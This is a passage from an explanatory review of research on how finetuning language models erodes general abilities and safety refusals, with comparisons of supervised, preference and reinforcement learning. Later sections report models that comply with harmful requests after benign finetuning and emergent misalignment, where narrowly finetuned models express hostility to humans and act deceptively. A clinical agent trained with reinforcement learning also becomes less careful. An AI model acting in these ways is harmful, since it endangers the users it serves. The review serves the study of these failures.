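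The average includes the safety tests, so the drops don't measure lost ability alone. Some may also reflect a change in how the model responds. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies to open-ended requests with GPT-4's, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of comparisons at the start, 42.0% after reinforcement learning on Countdown and 0.0% after supervised training on it. The supervised model may well be answering ordinary requests as if they were number puzzles, and its score can't be used to tell which abilities it has kept.

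The runs that trained on the starting model's own correct answers fit the KL account least well. Keeping only a model's correct answers amounts to sampling from the target that did best in the digit experiment. Yet Llama 3.2 1B, trained this way on MMLU, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. Its KL(starting‖new) was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO. The target was close to the starting model, but training overshot it, probably because Chen and colleagues drew only five answers per question and trained on the correct ones twice, at a high learning rate. With so few samples, a model can lower the supervised loss by becoming certain of those particular wordings.

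When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training on those answers caused mild forgetting or none, and it matched or beat the accuracy of the ordinary supervised runs. Supervised training on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run caused only slightly more forgetting than the reinforcement learning run itself.

### Do wrong answers protect old abilities?

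Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in a second way: it can learn from mistakes. In GRPO, the weight that answer $i$ receives in the update is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a model writes four answers and only one is correct. The correct answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the wrong answers less likely.

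Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found a large gap in forgetting between the two methods. Shenfeld and colleagues report that they originally credited this gap to such negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that explanation on the chemistry task by separating the effect of negative examples from the effect of training on the model's own answers. One method trained only on the model's own correct answers, while another, SimPO, used right and wrong answers from outside sources. The first retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO forgot like supervised finetuning. Chen and colleagues found a similar result with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that also learns nothing from wrong answers when rewards are 0 and 1. It usually learned less than GRPO but forgot little, losing at most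 7.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.9 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These results show that negative examples are not needed to limit forgetting and are not enough to limit it on their own.

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. Its score on MMMU, a general test with images, was 52.1% before training, 40.1% after supervised training and 54.2% after reinforcement learning. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they attribute the difference between the methods to selective updates instead of negative examples. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, each reward equals the mean, so all the weights are zero and the prompt has no effect. In supervised training, the same prompt has a high loss and produces a large update. The chemistry test doesn't rule out this revised explanation, because the method that ignored wrong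 answers also skipped any prompt the model never solved. The explanation now mostly fits within the on-policy account, since it describes one way in which training on a model's own answers limits change.

The size of their gap is harder to interpret, because the supervised runs used ten times the learning rate of the reinforcement learning runs and a much smaller batch. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports the same contrast on jigsaw puzzles, a task chosen because it was absent from pretraining data. Models learned the puzzles quickly with supervised training but forgot badly, while with reinforcement learning they learned more slowly but kept their prior knowledge.

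Shenfeld and colleagues also rejected the popular idea that reinforcement learning preserves existing abilities because it changes only a few weights. The updates only looked sparse because a low-precision number format rounded very small changes away. In higher precision, the updates were dense and performance was identical.

Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the favourable evidence comes mostly from outdated or overly similar benchmarks. They built a more varied sequence of reasoning tasks with images and found severe forgetting under standard reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues' simulations had suggested that this can happen when a new task is far from anything the starting model already does.

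### How far the KL law holds

Shenfeld and colleagues called the link between KL and forgetting an empirical law. Chen and colleagues' measurements broadly support it, since GRPO shifted their models less than supervised finetuning did and caused less forgetting. But the law often fails when the supervised runs are compared with each other. When Llama 3.2 1B learned MMLU from the larger model's answers, its KL was 48.4 and it lost 28.9 points on other tasks. When it learned from its own answers, its KL was lower, at 39.3, but it lost 34.6 points.

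Divergence seems to predict losses even less well across tasks. Qwen 2.5 1.5B diverged by 34.9 under GRPO on Countdown and lost 0.9 points, but under supervised training on its own MMLU answers it diverged by only 3.0 and lost 14.0 points. Part of this mismatch may be an artefact, because divergence accumulates over the tokens of an answer and so depends on length. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Even so, their correlation of 0.52 means that a straight line through all the runs would explain about 27% of the variation, far less than the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues obtained with a curve.

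Experiments that directly limit changes in a model's outputs give some support to the causal claim that keeping those outputs close to the starting model's protects general abilities. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), plain supervised training of two 3-billion-weight models gave the best results on the new tasks but severe losses elsewhere. Limiting how fast the outputs drifted kept general scores close to the starting model's and still gave strong gains on the new tasks. KL is a reasonable warning sign when a developer compares runs on one task, but a given value doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of forgetting across tasks and methods.

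### Which abilities fall and which hold

An average over a few benchmarks can hide a great deal. In *CapTrack*, Thede and colleagues finetuned seven chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical data. Each supervised dataset had 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field. Supervised training on the legal mixture produced these changes relative to the starting models, averaged over the sizes within each family:

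| What the tests measured | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the relevant points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mainly because of losses in maths and programming, while Qwen was stable. Every model family became only slightly worse at answering from a supplied passage and avoiding invented claims. Performance in other languages declined most, by as much as 29.4% in Llama. The ability to keep track of a conversation over several turns fell by 16.6% in Llama and 10.2% in Gemma.

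Users might welcome some of these changes. Gemma's tendency to attempt requests with missing information fell by 54.9%, which Thede and colleagues count as forgetting, but declining an impossible request can be the right response. Length and coverage have separate scores, so a shorter answer doesn't lower the coverage score if it still makes every relevant point.

Preference finetuning did much less damage than supervised finetuning. To rule out differences in data, Thede and colleagues ran a version of DPO with the same number of examples, mixture of subjects, learning rate and batch size as supervised finetuning. The average loss was 2.71% for DPO and 12.66% for supervised finetuning. In their main experiments, where they chose learning rates that gave similar performance in the specialist field, DPO lost 2.43%.

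The DPO result complicates the on-policy explanation, because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, as supervised finetuning does. But the starting model's probabilities appear in its loss. For any answer $y$, let $\rho(y)$ be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. Given a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, DPO raises

$$\ln \rho(y^+) - \ln \rho(y^-)$$

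and pushes less as this difference grows. Thede and colleagues suggest that the fixed reference model restrains the change. SimPO, the method that forgot like supervised training in Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry test, has no reference model, which fits their suggestion. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle it.

DPO could also reverse some of the damage from supervised training. Applied afterward, it reduced Llama's loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7% and turned a 14.1% loss in coverage into a 4.8% gain. DPO alone generally did little damage, but it lowered multilingual performance by about 9% in some families. GRPO, which Thede and colleagues tried on the medium-sized models, caused about as much forgetting on average as DPO, but it did more harm to some models' ability to carry out instructions reliably.

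Losses can be uneven within a single benchmark. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports how Llama 3 8B's MMLU-Pro scores changed after supervised training on LIMO, a small set of worked maths problems. Scores fell by 11.97% in engineering, 5.7% in physics and 5.39% in chemistry. They fell by only 0.89% in maths and 0.26% in history, which could be noise. Engineering, physics and chemistry were also among the worst-hit subjects for Qwen 2.5 7B. These subjects may have lost most because they share internal features with maths. Another explanation is that they need long calculations, so a change in how the model sets out its working would affect them first.

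A loss in one ability can also spoil a gain in another when a request needs both. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised finetuning cut general scores by 33.2 points on average. One model's maths accuracy rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but it no longer followed the required answer format.

### The alignment tax

Concern about such losses in chat models goes back to InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions with human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that reinforcement learning made the model more useful to users but worse on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax, since it gives developers a reason not to make models better behaved. They removed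 most of the loss by adding gradients from ordinary pretraining text to the reinforcement learning updates.

Reinforcement learning eroded InstructGPT's abilities but did almost no harm in the later experiments. A plausible explanation is that the rewards differed, though nobody has isolated this difference in a controlled test. InstructGPT learned from a reward model that scored the whole style of an answer across all kinds of request. Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues rewarded only checkable success on one narrow task, which leaves a model free to answer everything else as before. The later work does establish that supervised finetuning often erodes abilities more than reinforcement learning does, and *CapTrack* shows that preference finetuning can even restore some of what was lost.

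### Learning rate

A much simpler remedy, lowering the learning rate, may remove much of the damage. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed that many studies reporting severe forgetting had used fairly high learning rates, such as $5\times10^{-6}$ or $2\times10^{-5}$. They finetuned models on two tasks that open models do badly: MedCalc, which asks for medical calculations from a patient's notes, and ESCI, which asks how well a product matches a shopper's search. They measured general ability by the average score on IFEval, GSM8K (school maths) and HumanEval.

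Lowering the learning rate to $10^{-6}$ preserved much more general ability, as expected from smaller steps. Surprisingly, the models usually learned the new task about as well. The researchers chose the version of each model that did best on the new task before they looked at the general scores, so this result did not come from stopping early to protect old abilities. When the ESCI training answers contained only a label, without the reasoning behind it, the higher rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ was about as good as the lower one.

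To explain this, Lin and colleagues derived a bound. If training improves the loss on the new data by $\Delta$, then under their assumptions the loss on old data rises by at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step in the model's probabilities and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term. The first remains however small the steps become, so the theory doesn't promise that a low learning rate will abolish forgetting. They also show that the largest safe step gets smaller as the number of tokens the model finds very unlikely increases. Worked reasoning contains more such tokens than a bare label, which would explain the ESCI result.

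Using a small learning rate had limits in Lin and colleagues' own experiments. Gemma 3 4B had a general score of 0.67 after finetuning on MedCalc at a rate of $10^{-6}$. Averaging its weights with those of the starting model raised that score to 0.76, which suggests that about nine points of avoidable loss remained, though the averaging also more than halved its MedCalc score. The same averaging added less than one point for two Qwen models. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings the small rate also left a noticeable gap on the new task.

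In other experiments, lowering the learning rate sacrificed more performance on the new task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Galician and compared its answers with the starting model's. After ordinary supervised finetuning, the model won or tied 89.0% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement, but its average score on four general benchmarks fell by 14.3 points. A small learning rate reduced that drop to 0.7 points, but the win-or-tie rate fell to 77.5%. For a second model, it reduced the drop from 8.5 points to 1.8 and lowered the win-or-tie rate only from 97.0% to 94.0%. Chen and colleagues lowered the rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ when training a model on its own answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model could not reach the same accuracy on the new task even after ten passes through the data. *Robust Finetuning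 of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports that a lower rate slowed a robot policy's loss of general skills without stopping it and made the new skill less adaptable.

A lower learning rate can do more damage. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one pass of training on reasoning examples at $5\times10^{-5}$ lowered the IFEval score of Qwen3-14B-Base from 64.2% to 54.3%, while one pass at $10^{-5}$ lowered it to 40.5%. MMLU-Pro rose from 61.8% to 69.3% at the higher rate and fell to 58.6% at the lower one. A second pass at the lower rate raised MMLU-Pro to 69.4%, so the earlier drop came from incomplete training, but IFEval stayed low at 41.6%. The result limits Lin and colleagues' advice without refuting it, because this was a base model with no chat training to lose and even the lower rate was ten times the one they recommend.

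These findings bear on every comparison between supervised and other training:

| Experiment | Supervised learning rate | Rate for the other method |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language | $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, robot arm | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$ | same range |
| Chen and colleagues, 7–8 billion weights | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
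| Lai and colleagues | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Thede and colleagues, main experiments | $10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ (DPO) |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less even at equal learning rates, so learning rate can't fully explain the difference. But Shenfeld and colleagues' curves may overstate how much careful supervised finetuning makes a model forget, because the lowest supervised learning rate in their language experiments was ten times the one that worked for Lin and colleagues. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* also found that the learning rate mattered more than who wrote the text.

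*CapTrack*, by contrast, reports large losses in supervised runs that used the recommended learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Many of these losses were in other languages, conversation and default style, which Lin and colleagues' three general benchmarks do not measure. A small learning rate is the obvious first thing to try, but good scores on maths, code and instruction following are not enough to show that it worked.

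### Model size and length of pretraining

Earlier research had suggested that larger models forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their supervised chemistry runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started with better general scores, but all three sizes lost a substantial part of their general ability when trained to high accuracy in chemistry. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size up to 80 billion weights, but maths declined most in the small and medium models, and smaller models got worse at citing sources than larger ones did. The choice of model family often mattered more than size.

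Longer pretraining can make a model worse after finetuning, even though it gives finetuning a stronger model to start from. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Jacob Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a small open model performed worse after instruction finetuning than an earlier version of the same model that had seen less pretraining text. They traced this to the model becoming more sensitive as pretraining continued, so that a weight change of the same size, even a random one, did more damage. In the curvature estimate, this corresponds to a larger $F$.

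## Controlled experiments on safety behaviour

A company that finetunes a chatbot for customer service will test it on customer service, but may never check whether it still refuses to write malware. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show clearly that such a company could accidentally weaken its model's refusals.

They finetuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, on datasets that people commonly use to make models more helpful. Alpaca pairs about 52,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and Dolly is a similar collection from the software company Databricks. They also connected Llama 2 to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about pictures. They trained for one pass through each dataset. For Llama 2, they used the officially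 recommended settings, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 128 examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI let customers choose only the number of passes.

The safety test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmful compliance rates below count only replies that scored 5, so they leave out partly harmful answers.

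| Model and finetuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Llama 2 fully complied with one of the 330 requests before training on Alpaca and with 53 afterward. Refusals weakened most consistently for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, perhaps because the models' safety training had covered some subjects better than others. Qi and colleagues also found that finetuning meant to remove a model's safeguards can do so far more completely than finetuning on benign data.

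They suggested that the accidental loss could come from ordinary forgetting or from a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, since Alpaca and Dolly train a model to do as it is asked. Such a conflict should arise mainly with general instruction data. But *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and another open model, Mistral 7B, also became less safe after finetuning on school maths, on code, and on classifying sentences as positive or negative. These narrow tasks have little to do with general helpfulness, so forgetting probably plays a part.

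### Newer models and broken answers

Results on newer models are more mixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, finetuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 chat models with LoRA. They wanted to measure safety at the settings a practitioner would actually choose. For each task they therefore tried four LoRA configurations, trained for up to five passes, and picked the version with the highest accuracy on the task. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, then judged the replies to 1,840 harmful requests. These are the shares it judged harmful:

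| Model | Starting model | School maths | Science reasoning | Yes/no questions | Multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 17.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 35.8% |

Most of the changes are small, and some are improvements. The two alarming figures, for the Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science, are largely an artefact. The training answers were single letters, and the finetuned models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with a harmful request. The test therefore counted the loss of the ability to answer in sentences as a loss of safety. It may also have made the opposite error, since the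 low rate for Qwen 3 4B after training on yes/no questions could partly reflect useless answers.

Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the task kept improving. By the last pass, only the smallest Llama model was less safe on average than at the start. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovered. If older models behave the same way, Qi and colleagues would have tested them near their most harmful, after a single pass. Qi and colleagues' longer runs on Alpaca fit this, since further passes did not necessarily make the models less safe.

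Whether finetuning appears to make a model safer or less safe can depend on the test requests and on the judge that scores the replies. After finetuning on school maths, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the starting model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, but less safe on requests from another benchmark. As Llama 3.2 1B trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer of its replies as harmful, while a second judge, which checked for compliance instead of harm, flagged more. Differences of a few points between safety studies therefore mean very little unless the studies used the same requests and the same judge.

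### Which data do the damage

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several competing explanations for why safety degrades. Some concern the finetuning data, such as how closely it resembles the model's safety training, and others concern how far the weights move.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested the role of resemblance. Meta has not published the safety data behind its chat models, so they made their own chat models from the base versions of Llama 2. Each version learned from the same 52,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, which paired harmful prompts with responses in the style of Meta's chat model. To choose these examples, they ran the safety data and the later finetuning data through a model without safety training and compared the internal vectors that each produced. One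 version then learned from the safety examples most similar to the later task, one from the least similar, and one from a random selection. Finally, they finetuned every version on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and measured the share of harmful replies:

| Model, finetuning data, number of safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
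| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca, 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca, 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum, 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum, 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca, 5,000 | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca, 1,000 | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum, 5,000 | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum, 1,000 | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |

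In every row, the safest model was the one whose safety data least resembled the finetuning data. It was 3 to 10 percentage points safer than the model whose safety data were most similar. Hsiung and colleagues infer that when safety training covers a narrow range of examples, new data from the same range easily overwrite it. They advise companies that offer finetuning to start from a model whose safety data are unlike the customer's data.

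Several details weaken the case that similarity increases the damage. In three of the four Alpaca rows, random examples did worse than the most similar ones, but they would always fall in the middle if the damage rose steadily with similarity. Part of the largest gap may also have existed before the finetuning. Averaged over the tasks in the study, the 13B model with 5,000 safety examples initially gave harmful replies 16.7% of the time when those examples were similar and 10.3% when they were dissimilar. The 7B versions started almost level, so their gaps of 3 to 7 points are cleaner evidence. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. After finetuning on Alpaca, the 7B model gave harmful replies 32.3% of the time if it had learned from all 7,774 safety prompts and 55.3% if it had learned from none.

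Another experiment points in the opposite direction. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA, a set of detailed explanations written by GPT-4. Harmful compliance was 16.0% after Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca, but zero after 15,000 ORCA examples and 0.2% after 50,000. ORCA was the most similar of the three to a public collection of safety data. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues compared ORCA with that public collection rather than with the data Meta had used. The similarity scores were also tiny, at 0.013 for ORCA and 0.002 for Dolly, and Kim and colleagues doubt that similarity alone explains the difference. But the ORCA result shows that ordinary instruction data can leave refusals intact, even with full finetuning.

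Choosing training examples carefully can reduce the damage without preventing it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, researchers picked the 100 benign examples whose gradients conflicted least with those of safety training. Full finetuning on these did less damage than finetuning on 100 random examples, but the models still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests.

### The language of the data and of the test

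Nearly all of this work is in English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless English examples with the help of a language model and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to finetune six small chat models (0.6 to 4 billion weights) from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families on each language separately. Then they tested each model on SORRY-Bench in English and in its finetuning language, with prompts that native speakers had checked.

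The same content had very different effects depending on the language. Training Gemma 3 4B on English hardly changed its behaviour in English, but after training on Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this, because training on other languages generally made this model comply less in English. Llama 3.2 3B became more compliant in English whichever language it was trained on. In the smallest Gemma model, compliance in English rose from 30.2% to 65.5% after training on English and to 76.8% after training on Hindi.

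The Qwen models mostly moved the other way. Qwen 3 0.6B's compliance with harmful requests in English fell from 83.2% to 69.8% after English training and to 36.5% after Hindi training. It also answered fewer harmless requests, so it was probably losing general ability rather than becoming safer. The smallest Gemma model answered harmless requests about as often as before, so its rise in harmful compliance looks like a real loss of refusals.

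Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent link between these changes in compliance and ability, measured by a shortened version of MMLU. Compliance rose while ability fell in the smallest Llama model, and generally fell while ability held steady or rose in three other models. But more compliant versions of the smallest Gemma model also tended to score higher, and Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker form of the same pattern. A good score on a knowledge test is therefore not evidence that a model's refusals remain intact after finetuning.

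The fourfold figure needs some care because models usually complied less in other languages before finetuning, and a low starting rate makes the ratio larger. Poor command of a language can keep a model from giving a usable harmful answer, so some of the rise might come from better Portuguese. Hawkins and colleagues raise this possibility, but Irish was the only language in which finetuning consistently changed how well the models predicted ordinary text. Irish also had the worst training data. Native speakers judged 17% of the Irish translations they checked to be inaccurate, compared with 2% or less in the other languages.

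### Training settings

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings, and not an unavoidable conflict between new skills and safety, cause much of the damage. Qi and colleagues had already seen that higher learning rates and smaller batches made their models less safe. Kim and colleagues varied both more systematically, along with the number of batches whose gradients are added together before each update. When gentler settings slowed learning, they added more passes through the data to compensate. Their best settings for training on Dolly gave these results:

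| | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests answered, ordinary settings | 16.0% | 63.5% | 49.0% |
| The same, best settings | 4.6% | 13.3% | 18.3% |
| Jailbreak prompts answered, ordinary settings | 57.5% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| The same, best settings | 48.9% | 66.7% | 65.7% |
| Difficult harmless requests answered, ordinary settings | 80.5% | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| The same, best settings | 74.8% | 80.0% | 77.6% |

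The improvement is large for plain requests, and Llama 2's instruction-following score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. Kim and colleagues' summary figure of under 5% harmful compliance applies only to Llama models trained on Dolly. With Alpaca, the best settings left harmful compliance at 8.1%. All three models also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, so part of the gain, particularly on jailbreak prompts, may come from a general increase in caution.

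Their explanation is that a model remains safe within a region of weights around its starting point, and that this region is narrower than the one in which it remains useful. To test this, they added random noise to the weights of Llama 2. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's safety had disappeared, while its usefulness was declining only slowly. This is consistent with the curvature estimate, by which a random update does almost no harm, because that estimate is for short updates. Noise of 0.004 on each of 7 billion weights adds up to a shift of length $0.004\sqrt{7\times10^9} \approx 335$.

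Other experiments support part of the argument. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, LoRA cut harmful compliance after finetuning on Dolly from 16.0% to 3.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA throughout and saw little damage at the settings that worked best for the task. When Hawkins and colleagues repeated some runs with the LoRA correction scaled to a quarter of its usual strength, English training raised the smallest Gemma model's compliance in English by 14 points instead of 35.

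But gentler training didn't always help. When the same Gemma model trained on Hindi and answered in Hindi, its compliance rose from 16.6% to 43.3% with the weaker correction and to 42.0% with the stronger one. Springer and colleagues' small Qwen model also became much more harmful when they finetuned it on school maths with LoRA. There may also be a limit to what settings can achieve. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much safety and new capability a model can combine, even when the developer tries to protect safety. These limits depend partly on how similar the data are and on the shape of the safety loss around the starting model.

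Poor settings explain much of the damage in the early experiments, but not all of it. Finding good settings also takes many trial runs, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Their safest settings for Alpaca produced a slightly less useful model than the ordinary ones (4.67 against 4.98 out of 10), so a developer who looked only at task performance would have chosen the less safe model. Qi and colleagues followed the official recommendations in their Llama 2 runs, which shows that these losses can occur even when developers follow the documentation.

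### Supervised, preference and reinforcement finetuning

Supervised finetuning usually erodes general abilities more than preference or reinforcement finetuning does. The evidence on refusals is more limited, and much of it concerns adding safety behaviour rather than preserving it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared four kinds of supervised finetuning and two kinds of preference finetuning, first for removing safety and then for restoring it. Models kept most of their general ability when safety was removed, whereas restoring safety often succeeded only partly and tended to reduce general ability. DPO restored safety best overall, but it reduced the general ability of Llama 3.1 8B more than the other methods did. In some cases, further safety training made a model less safe. Over five rounds of removal and restoration, Llama 3.1's general ability declined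 modestly, and each restoration tended to leave the model a little less safe than the one before. Developers therefore have good reason to prevent a loss of safety instead of planning to repair it later.

Zhang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* provides indirect evidence that it preserves safety: in the larger models, reinforcement learning barely lowered an average score that included two safety tests. A collapse in safety would probably have lowered that average more, unless gains on other tests offset it, but the average doesn't show how refusals changed.

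On-policy training can make a medical agent less safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), a model learned from supervised examples to handle requests for repeat prescriptions, including asking safety questions before deciding, and was then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The total reward rose, but the average number of questions fell from 2.8 to 1.3, and the model's score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. A variant of GRPO designed to credit individual steps did little better, with 1.6 questions and a score of 0.043. The supervised model had been asking too many questions in harmless cases, so asking fewer raised the reward, but the model also became less careful in dangerous cases.

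This is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities, because the clinical reward directly favoured less caution. Training on a model's own outputs limits accidental changes but does not protect behaviour that the reward discourages. Reinforcement learning on maths problems would therefore probably leave refusals intact, but rewarding an assistant for completing as many requests as possible might weaken them.

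On-policy training seems to be a good way to add safety. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared it with imitation of fixed safe answers in five model configurations. On-policy training made the models less harmful on average, preserved more of their reasoning and led them to refuse fewer harmless requests. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning gave reasoning models a better balance of safety and reasoning than supervised training did. The benefits of supervised training depended heavily on how well the safety data suited the model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), student models learned from a teacher that had been exposed to safety material since pretraining. The students became safer when the teacher corrected text they had written than when they learned from the teacher's text. In some cases, learning from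 the teacher's text left a student less robust than ordinary safety training would have.

These experiments stop once the model has learned to be safe. To show that on-policy training preserves refusals, researchers would have to start with a safe model, train copies of it on the same unrelated task, one with each method, until they performed equally well, and then compare their refusals.

### New harmful dispositions

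The damage described so far is that a model agrees to harmful requests it would once have refused. Some kinds of finetuning cause a different problem, in which a model volunteers harmful answers to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Gulati and Raval (2026) recount in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* that models finetuned only to write insecure code went on, without any jailbreak, to express hostility to humans, give malicious advice about everyday life and act deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming.

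A list of harmful requests would not reliably detect emergent misalignment, because the harm appears in answers to ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment also came from finetuning on insecure code, which is harmful in a narrow way, whereas Alpaca and school maths data contain nothing harmful. Evidence of it therefore doesn't show that benign finetuning gives a model new harmful aims.

Gulati and Raval looked for the same effect in Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. They finetuned it with LoRA on photographs of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it ordinary questions about other pictures and, separately, questions in text alone. They sampled three answers to each question, had another model score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (severely misaligned), and kept the worst. Before finetuning, the model averaged 1.4 on the questions with pictures. After finetuning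 with a LoRA rank of 128, it averaged 70.7 with pictures and 41.2 with text alone. At rank 8, it averaged 39.1 with pictures but only 1.2 with text alone, so testing with text alone would not have revealed the problem.

The text results are better evidence than the picture results that the model generalised from its narrow training, because many of the test photographs probably showed people, and the finetuned model tended to answer with stereotypes about them, which is close to what it had learned in training. Keeping the worst of three answers also raises the scores, although the averages showed the same trends. Gulati and Raval report the same score, 39.12 with an uncertainty of 1.51, for a mixture with only 10% harmful data and for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error. The comparison between pictures and text at rank 128 does not depend on either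 result.

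## Evidence from inside the model: erased or only suppressed

Tests of a model's answers can show that finetuning has weakened an ability, but not whether the ability has been erased from the weights or only suppressed, meaning that it is still there but the model no longer uses it. A developer may be able to restore a suppressed ability with just a new prompt or a few examples, but would have to teach an erased one again.

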